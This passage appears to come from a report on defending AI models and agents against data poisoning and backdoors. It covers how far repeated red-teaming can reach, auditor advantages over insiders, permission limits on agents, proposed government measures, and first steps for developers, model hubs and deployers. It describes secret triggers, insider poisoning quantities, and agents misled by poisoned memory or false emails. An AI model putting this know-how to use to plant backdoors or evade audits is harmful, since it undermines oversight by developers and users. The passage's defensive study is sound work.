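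Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually cover every attack in a finite set if each remaining attack always has some minimum chance above zero of being found, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% confident of finding them all. But random testing has almost no chance of hitting a secret trigger made of random characters, so finding one this way would take an impossibly large number of rounds.

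Forethought suggests giving auditors advantages that attackers lack, such as more computing power and the chance to retrain the model after the attacker has finished. This is realistic against an outsider, but an insider may be able to act after the audit.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Banerjee and Aarne also argue for a defence that assumes nobody can be certain a model is clean. They would give an agent narrow tasks and only the information it needs, isolate it from other systems, monitor its actions, and require separate models to agree before it takes an important action.

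A rule that the agent can pay only accounts a person has confirmed would make all four routes harder for the criminal in the earlier example, since each has to end in a payment. The rule also makes the agent less useful, because someone has to confirm each new account. Banerjee and Aarne consider this approach the least developed of those they recommend.

They would invest in all of these defences together rather than rank them. Because they doubt that companies will pay for enough protection themselves, they propose four government measures:

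1. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security, and private specialists would try to poison models in isolated copies of the companies' systems.
2. NIST would write voluntary standards with three levels of protection, for attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion.
3. A new centre would let AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks.
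4. Government research agencies would fund work on detecting backdoors, securing training systems and controlling untrusted models.

The proposed tests would be especially useful for setting defense budgets if they measured how attack success changes with the amount of poison. Treating an attacker's budget as a full measure of strength would make the standards less reliable.

### Different defenders, different first steps

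**A frontier developer**, a company that trains the most capable models, controls the data, the training and the audits. It should probably spend first on protecting the later stages of training, where Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples. If an insider could add 10,000, a filter would have to remove more than 99% of them to leave fewer than 100. The developer could make it harder to add them by requiring two people to approve changes, keeping tamper-proof logs, and signing model files so that any alteration shows.

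The basic measures needn't be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the theft of research ideas, found that the lower levels of security mostly match good industry practice, while the highest would change how a company works and might need government help. Many of the same controls on staff and systems would protect training data. Once these controls are in place, the developer can measure a dose-response curve for a realistic payload, with several training runs at each dose, and use it to decide whether a better web filter is worth the money.

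**A model hub**, a site that hosts other people's models, usually can't inspect how they were trained or control what users let them do. It can scan every upload, verify who published it and sign the files so that nobody can replace them unnoticed. Scanning is worthwhile because one check protects everyone who downloads the model, but false alarms make it less useful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models are poisoned. A scanner that catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones. The hub would need a second, more expensive check for flagged models. It should also limit how often an uploader can test new versions, or an attacker could keep adjusting a model until it passed.

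**A company deploying an agent** can do little about poison in a model it bought, but it controls what the agent reads, remembers and does. It should first limit permissions for the actions that could cause the greatest loss, such as payments, then restrict what can enter memory and make bad notes easy to find and delete. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A company could do the same for important decisions, but this gives less protection if the developers trained on the same poisoned web pages or the models read the same false email.
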